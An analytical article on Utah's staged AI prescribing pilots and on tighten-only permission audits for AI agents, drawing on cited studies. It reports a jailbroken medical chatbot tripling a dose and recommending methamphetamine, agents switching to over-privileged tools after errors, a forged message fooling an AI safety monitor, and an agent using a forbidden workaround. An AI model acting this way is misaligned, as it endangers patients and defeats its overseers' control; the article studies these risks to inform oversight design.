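| Physicians approve beforehand | First 100 patients | Originally the first 250 patients |
| Physicians review afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| Physicians check a sample | Weekly, or at least 10% monthly | 5–10% monthly |
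| Published thresholds for advancing | 95% agreement and no missed hard stops | None in the signed agreement |

The state has since made it harder for Doctronic's AI to advance. Each group of medicines now moves to the second stage separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This is considerably better than the old rule, under which 250 patients renewing one drug each would have provided an average of 1.3 cases per drug. A good record with allergy tablets could then have given the AI independence with blood thinners. The state also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Utah can therefore tighten some permissions after a review while leaving a way to loosen others.

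The early results are mixed. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. Physicians would therefore have disagreed with six or seven recommended renewals for every 100 requests. In the second stage, such renewals would reach the pharmacy before a physician saw them.

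That 91% would fail the 95% test for Nolla's AI, although renewals involve different decisions. A disagreement also isn't necessarily a dangerous mistake. In an update about three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements as minor-to-moderate risk at most. But the sample was small and the reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic. An independent review has since begun.

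The same update acknowledged that the state had no robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later stages. The main expected benefit is to save physicians time, which can't happen while they still approve every renewal. If the AI never advanced to those later stages, the state would learn something about its safety but very little about its usefulness.

### What an error-free record shows

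Suppose that physicians find no serious errors in Nolla's first 100 patients. If every case is independent and has the same chance *p* of a serious error, the chance of a clean record over *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The upper bound is about 3% after 100 cases and 0.6% after 500. The true rate may be much lower, but the record can't show that. An AI that made a serious error in 1% of cases would still have a 37% chance of making none in its first 100.

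At the upper bound of 3%, the next 400 patients would include about 12 serious errors, which physicians would find only after the prescriptions had gone out. That may be acceptable for acne creams, particularly if patients can stop using them when something goes wrong, but it would be much harder to accept for blood thinners. Even after 500 clean cases, the upper bound of 0.6% would mean 60 serious errors in every 10,000 patients.

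The calculation also assumes that the reviewers notice every serious error. Approval fatigue could easily make them miss half, and a clean record over 100 cases would then be consistent with an error rate of about 6%. Using two physicians should help, unless both have the same incomplete information.

A perfect record on hard stops may be even weaker evidence, because only some patients should trigger one. If ten of the first 100 patients need one and the AI stops all ten, the upper bound on the share it misses is 26%. The state could get better evidence by testing the AI on simulated patients who should trigger a hard stop. About 300 with no misses would lower the bound to 1%, at least for the kinds of cases tested. The office plans for independent auditors to stress-test the safeguards.

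The 95% agreement test has a similar weakness. If the AI agreed with physicians in exactly 95 of 100 cases, its long-run agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%.

Later patients may also differ from the first ones. People who join a pilot early may be younger or more comfortable with technology, and some later patients may have learned which answers get them the drug they want. The AI can change too. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of its agreement, describes training the AI on clinical outcomes and regularly updating its guidelines, but the agreement doesn't restart the patient count after an update. If a new version had treated only 50 of the 500 patients and made no errors, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 6%. The earlier cases would still be useful evidence if the update was minor, and the company could run them through the new version to see which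 decisions changed.

Once physicians check only a sample, they may take a while to discover a new fault. With a random 10% sample, any single error has a 90% chance of going unchecked. A recurring fault would have to affect 22 patients before the sample had a 90% chance of including at least one of them. At the 5% minimum in Doctronic's agreement, it would have to affect 45. Patients and pharmacists may report a problem sooner if they can see it.

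A clean record supports the next step, moving from approving each prescription to reviewing every one soon afterwards. It gives weaker support for checking only a sample, and almost none for adding riskier drugs.

### Physicians' objections and the state's replies

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it was live. They argued that renewing a prescription requires clinical judgement, because a physician may need to adjust the dose or notice a new drug interaction, and that without it patients could stay on outdated treatment "for months or years".

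The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explained that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, that the AI had to ask about side effects and interactions, and that patients would still have to see a clinician regularly. Several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before it began, though the board had not.

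The reply is a good reason not to suspend the first stage, but it doesn't settle whether the state should move to the second. In the second stage, physicians would review decisions only after the fact, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The state can hold the pilot back or cancel it, but that safeguard depends on whether the state's benchmarks can detect the errors that matter.

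The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine physicians and medical students, argued in a June letter to the board that agreement rates alone don't show that the AI is safe to use independently. One reason is that the AI and the reviewer may make the same mistake. Board minutes published by the State of Utah record a member's concern that patients may leave out part of their medical history, intentionally or not. If a patient doesn't mention a pregnancy, the AI and both physicians might approve the same unsuitable cream, and the state would count this as agreement. Following up with patients after treatment would reveal some of these errors, and comparing the AI with physicians who examined the patients themselves would reveal more.

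Physicians also leave things out or fail to ask about them, so it is fairer to compare the pilots with ordinary care than with a perfect record. For that, the state would need to know how often ordinary renewals go wrong, and neither pilot's benchmarks include that figure.

Security researchers got Doctronic's public chatbot to triple a patient's dose of pain medication and to recommend methamphetamine as a treatment, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The pilot has some safeguards that the public chatbot lacks, and the office judged that they make harm to typical users unlikely. That judgment is more reassuring about patients who answer honestly than about anyone who sets out to manipulate the AI. A physician who approves each prescription may be most likely to notice the manipulation.

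The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals. State officials are also helping to draft a law on clinical AI for 2027. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that the draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider's evaluation of the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them. In the second stage, physicians would still look at every prescription the AI sends on its own, but only after it was sent, so their review would not meet that definition.

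## What repeated tighten-only audits do to a working agent

Utah's regulators are deciding about one permission, and they can compare the AI's prescriptions with physicians' decisions. An auditor of a general-purpose agent may have to judge hundreds of permissions without any similar comparison. Some of these judgements will be wrong, and under a tighten-only rule later audits can't restore permissions that were removed by mistake, so these mistakes accumulate.

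### How well anyone can tell what an agent needs

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can work out which permissions a task requires, using 120 tasks. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task. Each model received a task and the computer environment for it, then listed the files that the agent should be able to read, write or execute. Programs checked whether the task and an attack could each succeed under the model's list.

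Leading models often left out permissions the task required while also granting unused or sensitive ones, so their errors were not simply a matter of being too cautious or too generous. Extra reasoning only made each model more consistent in its own pattern of errors.

The researchers split the job into two steps. The model first walked through the task and listed everything it might need, then checked each entry for whether the task justified it and how sensitive it was. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too little, and attacks succeeded less often against every model. A tighten-only audit resembles the checking step alone, since it can remove entries but can't add missing ones.

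In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) measured both kinds of error. The study used 600 task descriptions from an invented company, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it needed. Noyan trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 of them and tested it on the other 100. Noyan also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, on the same 100 after giving it six examples.

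| | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks denied a permission they needed | 21% | 11% |
| Tasks granted a permission they didn't need | 23% | 42% |

Noyan decided beforehand that a usable system must deny needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and must be correct in at least 90% of its grants, averaged across the permissions. No setting of either model met both conditions. The strictest setting made RoBERTa's grants more accurate but left 27% of tasks without a permission they needed.

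Excess permissions were also easier to target than missing ones. Three of the 15 permissions accounted for 58% of RoBERTa's unnecessary grants, so a company could remove much of the excess by checking those three. The missing permissions were spread almost evenly across twelve of the 15.

Noyan also tried rules that remove one permission from a risky pair, such as reading a database and sending web requests. When Noyan applied them to everything a department's agents might use, the rules reduced risk-weighted access by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions in the pair.

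Counting removed permissions can make mistakes like these look like progress. Adding departmental limits to RoBERTa's predictions raised the measured reduction in risk from 84.2% to 84.4%, but the whole increase came from two tasks that lost a permission they needed.

Part of the difficulty is that users often don't say what they are authorising. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary when the request left out details. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* reports that the permission checkers in three coding agents approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions when working from users' original requests. When the researchers spelled out the authorisation rules and reran the tasks, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action. So an auditor may learn more by asking the owner to write down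 what the agent's job includes than by studying its past requests.

Another option is to remove a permission experimentally. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this for the instruction files that coding agents read when they start work on a project. The tool removes one of the permissions a file requests, reruns the task in a sandbox and checks whether the result still passes its tests. If it does, the tool marks the permission as unnecessary and the file as suspicious. It flagged all 314 malicious files and three of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of $0.22 per file.

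A test like this is practical to run before many removals, but it shows only that the agent can complete the tested task without the permission. Aletheia also tests each permission separately, so if an agent could download a component from either of two servers, it might mark both permissions as unnecessary. An auditor who removed both would break the task.

### How failures distort the records

Auditors who rely on records of use also have to allow for agents that use more powerful permissions than they need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), six of 11 agents did so in over 30% of cases. Each of the 544 scenarios offered three narrow tools and three powerful ones, any of which could do the job. The narrow tools returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection. The researchers counted how often an agent used a powerful tool within five turns while it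 still had an untried narrow one.

Qwen3-8B, a small model, had the highest rate, at 64.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest, at under 3%. Failures made agents much more likely to switch to a powerful tool. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in only five scenarios, but in 13 after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) compares the same scenarios with and without the errors. Two Qwen3 models used a powerful tool in 8% and 6% of scenarios without the errors, and switched to one too early in 57% and 63% of scenarios with them.

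An audit that removes a needed permission causes failures. If an agent loses permission to edit single records, it may start using a database administrator's tool, and the next audit might keep that access. Repeated audits could leave the agent with fewer but more dangerous permissions.

The benchmark's errors were temporary and unrelated to permissions, so agents might react differently to a message saying an audit had removed their access. Agents also differ in how they handle failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. It completed only 20% of the tasks because it stopped when a second attempt would have worked. After an audit, however, a report like that would give the auditor a chance to correct a mistaken removal.

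Companies can make the records more reliable by telling agents how powerful each tool is and instructing them to use the least powerful one that will do. For the large model Qwen3.5-397B, both steps together raised the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool from 19% to 51%. Labeling the tools without giving the instruction mostly just delayed the switch to a powerful tool.

### Twelve audits in a simple model

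A simple model with made-up numbers can illustrate how audit errors accumulate. Suppose an agent starts with every permission it needs, and each quarterly audit wrongly removes 5% of the needed permissions that remain. If *e* is this error rate and nobody restores anything, the share left after *k* audits is

*A*ₖ = (1 − *e*)ᵏ

An error rate of 5% is plausible. If each of Noyan's tasks needed three permissions and the errors were independent, the results would imply that RoBERTa missed about 8% of needed permissions and Claude Haiku about 4%. An auditor with good usage records might do better.

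Now suppose that each quarter somebody restores a share *r* of the permissions that were already missing when the quarter began. The share available then changes from one audit to the next according to

*A*ₖ₊₁ = (1 − *e*)*A*ₖ + *r*(1 − *A*ₖ)

and settles at *r* ÷ (*r* + *e*). If people restore half of the missing permissions each quarter, this is 0.5 ÷ 0.55, or about 91%.

Many tasks need several permissions at once. The table also shows the chance that an agent still has every permission for a task that needs five, if the removals are independent.

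| Audits completed | Needed permissions left, none restored | Needed permissions left, half of missing restored | Five-permission task possible, none restored | Five-permission task possible, half of missing restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 77% | 77% |
| 4 | 81% | 91% | 36% | 63% |
| 8 | 66% | 91% | 13% | 62% |
| 12 | 54% | 91% | 5% | 62% |

After three years with no permissions restored, the agent still has just over half of the permissions it needs but can do only about one in 20 of the tasks that need five permissions. For 90% of those tasks to remain possible, the auditors' error rate would have to be below about 0.18%, or one needed permission in 570.

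Restoring half of the missing permissions each quarter helps a great deal, but 38% of tasks that need five permissions would still lack at least one. Halving the error rate as well would reduce this to 22%. Restoring permissions faster would help more than halving the error rate. If someone reversed every mistaken removal within two days, which Netflix's rollback command would make easy, these tasks would have all five permissions more than 99% of the time, even with the original error rate.

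Assuming that permissions are removed independently may make the results look too bad. If a task's five permissions belong to one role and the audit keeps or removes the whole role, the chance of having all five after 12 audits is 54% instead of 5%. The real figure is probably between the two.

Mistaken removals also mostly affect permissions the agent rarely uses, because the audits are based on 90 days of use. A permission that the agent needs four times a year, at random times, has only a 0.4% chance of surviving 12 such audits.

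The losses would therefore probably come quickly and then level off once only frequently used permissions remained. If the agent rarely used a tenth of the permissions it needs, it might keep about 90% of them rather than 54%. That is much less alarming, although the missing tenth could include the permissions it needs to recover from a serious failure.

### What agents do without the permissions they expect

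A missing permission doesn't always make a task impossible. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks under increasingly strict security policies. The strictest policy removed administrator privileges, limited internet access to approved destinations and made most of the file system read-only.

Under this policy, the standard solution still worked for 50 tasks. The researchers found another permitted solution for 32 more, and the remaining seven were impossible. The simple model therefore overestimates the damage, because it counts every task with a missing permission as impossible.

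But every agent did worse. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest rise in cost, while Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success and cost 21% more. A company that measured only completed tasks could miss much of the harm from tightening.

In most of the additional failures, the agent ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution rather than giving up early. The researchers hadn't told the agents about the restrictions, so clearer messages might have helped. If agents at work behave similarly, mistakenly removing a permission may just seem to make an agent's work worse, and the agent's owner may blame the model instead of the audit.

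Missing permission to read something can be particularly hard to notice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an account of a year of internal agent deployments in which overly narrow permissions left agents deciding from incomplete information. For example, an agent that can read only some of a company's error reports might confidently blame the wrong program for a failure. According to the same account, broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences.

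### When the agent's work changes

Even perfect audits can leave an agent short of permissions if its work changes. Suppose that each quarter the agent stops needing 5% of its permissions and starts needing the same number of new ones. If nobody can add permissions, after 12 quarters it will have about 54% of the permissions it needs. If each audit also mistakenly removed 5% of the permissions the agent still needed, this would fall to about 29%.

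An agent that starts with too many permissions may already have some that it will need later. Accurate audits remove them because the agent does not need them at the time.

Needs can also change within a single task. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that changes a timeout setting in one file and then must carry the change over to another. Its proposed system lets the agent request access to the second file when it reaches that step, if the task's rules allowed for such a request in advance. The access ends with the step. As with leases, this softens a tighten-only rule only if audits don't shrink the list of permissions the agent may request.

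### How many stale permissions remain

Changing work also leaves stale permissions behind. Suppose that the agent needs 80 permissions and someone grants new ones as its work changes. At the same 5% rate, four permissions become stale each quarter. Without audits, the agent would have 48 stale permissions after three years. If *n* permissions become stale each quarter and every audit removes a share *q* of all the stale ones, their number settles at

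*n* ÷ *q* before each audit and *n*(1 − *q*) ÷ *q* after it

If an agent gains four stale permissions a quarter and each quarterly audit removes half of those it has, the total settles at eight before each audit and four afterwards. Regular removal therefore works well, even if each audit misses half of the stale permissions.

This benefit doesn't require a tighten-only rule, because an audit that can also add permissions may remove just as many. A tighten-only rule would help only if it prevented unnecessary additions. Suppose letting audits add permissions produced one more stale permission each quarter. The agent would then have ten stale permissions before each audit and five after. If the audits also removed 80% of stale permissions instead of half, it would have about six before and one after.

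Reviewers who approve almost everything are a bigger problem. If each audit removed only a tenth of the stale permissions, the agent would have 40 of them before each audit and 36 afterwards, even if no audit ever added a permission.

### The case for never adding permissions

Advocates of a tighten-only rule can reply that these calculations treat all permissions as equal. An agent that lacks a permission may finish late, while one with a permission it shouldn't have may delete a company's backups or publish its customers' records. Noyan makes a similar point, that denying a needed permission makes the agent less useful but gives an attacker nothing to exploit. It may be worth accepting many delays to prevent one harm that can't be undone.

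Reviewers hear far more complaints about missing access than about excess access. A tighten-only rule lets a reviewer refuse a team's request without winning the argument. However, if someone else can grant the access, the team will ask them instead, so the rule protects the reviewer more than the company.

The evidence for adding a permission may also be false. If audits can only remove permissions, nobody can use false evidence in an audit to gain access. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites a test of a system in which an AI monitor rates the danger of each action out of ten and a person must approve any action rated three or higher. A forged user message lowered the average rating of a harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the rating fell below three.

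A tighten-only rule makes automated audits safer. The audit software needs permission to remove access but not to grant it, so an attacker who took control of the software could interrupt the agent's work but couldn't give the agent new permissions. Compliance with the rule is also easy to check, because every permission on the new list must have been on the old one.

Zabolotnii proposes a less absolute rule for high-risk agents, under which low confidence in an agent may reduce its autonomy, but high confidence never lets it skip a required check. If a reviewer doesn't respond in time, the agent waits or stops, and can't treat the silence as approval. A qualified person can still approve the action. This would provide much of the protection that advocates of a tighten-only rule want without making mistaken removals of permissions permanent.

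### New identities and other ways around the rule

The main argument against a tighten-only rule is that nobody can lift a restriction imposed by mistake. The longer an agent works under the rule, the more reason its owner has to get around it, and the simplest way is to replace the agent with a new one.

Suppose an agent starts with 80 permissions that it needs and 160 that it doesn't. Each audit removes half of the unneeded permissions and, by mistake, 5% of the needed ones. After a year with four audits, the agent has about 65 needed permissions and 10 unneeded ones. If an auditor could restore the 15 missing permissions, the agent would have 90. If the owner instead registers a new agent with the original permissions, the new agent has all 240.

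An owner who did this every year would have an agent with an average of 75 unneeded permissions, even though every audit followed the rule. The new agent would also have no usage history, so the next auditor would know less about what it needs.

A company can stop an agent from resetting its own restrictions, for instance by not letting it start a new session, as Parkinson and colleagues propose. Surapani and colleagues note that in a well-designed system, authority only narrows as one agent delegates to another. Even with these measures, a person with enough authority can still set up a new agent.

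The company could apply the rule to the combined permissions of all an owner's agents, so that a replacement would start with the old agent's reduced permissions. But an owner who took on a new project would then have no legitimate way to give an agent the access it needed. An exception for new projects would be sensible, though it would give owners an incentive to describe old work as new.

A replacement agent with a new identity may still have methods its predecessor saved. Zabolotnii describes an agent that found a way around the rules of its task environment and used it despite an explicit instruction not to. The software saved the method for reuse, and the agent later refined it. A replacement that inherited methods like this one would have both the original broad permissions and its predecessor's workarounds.

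### Which assumptions matter most

Mistakes made under a tighten-only rule are mostly an inconvenience if people can restore access by another route within a day or two. Otherwise, even a low error rate eventually matters, because wrongly removed permissions accumulate. Changing work can cause the same problem without any errors, since an agent may later need a permission that was correctly removed. The rule may never affect an agent that does one unchanging job for three months.

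The choice also depends on how much harm a permission could do. Let *P* be the chance that the agent needs a missing permission and *L* the loss per quarter if it needs the permission and doesn't have it. Let *d* be the chance per quarter that restoring the permission leads to serious harm, and *H* the cost of that harm. Restoring it is worthwhile if

*P* × *L* > *d* × *H*

Suppose an auditor is 90% sure that the agent needs the permission, and going without it would cost $2,000 a quarter. If the possible harm is $10,000, perhaps from a few wrong replies to customers, the auditor should restore the permission unless the chance of harm is above 18% a quarter. If the possible harm is $1 million, the limit is 0.18%.

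If the harm is $100 million, the chance has to be below about one in 55,000 a quarter. No auditor could reliably estimate such a small chance from a few years of records, so it would be reasonable never to restore that permission, however often the agent asks for it. That would make little sense for the $10,000 permission, but a tighten-only rule requires it in both cases.
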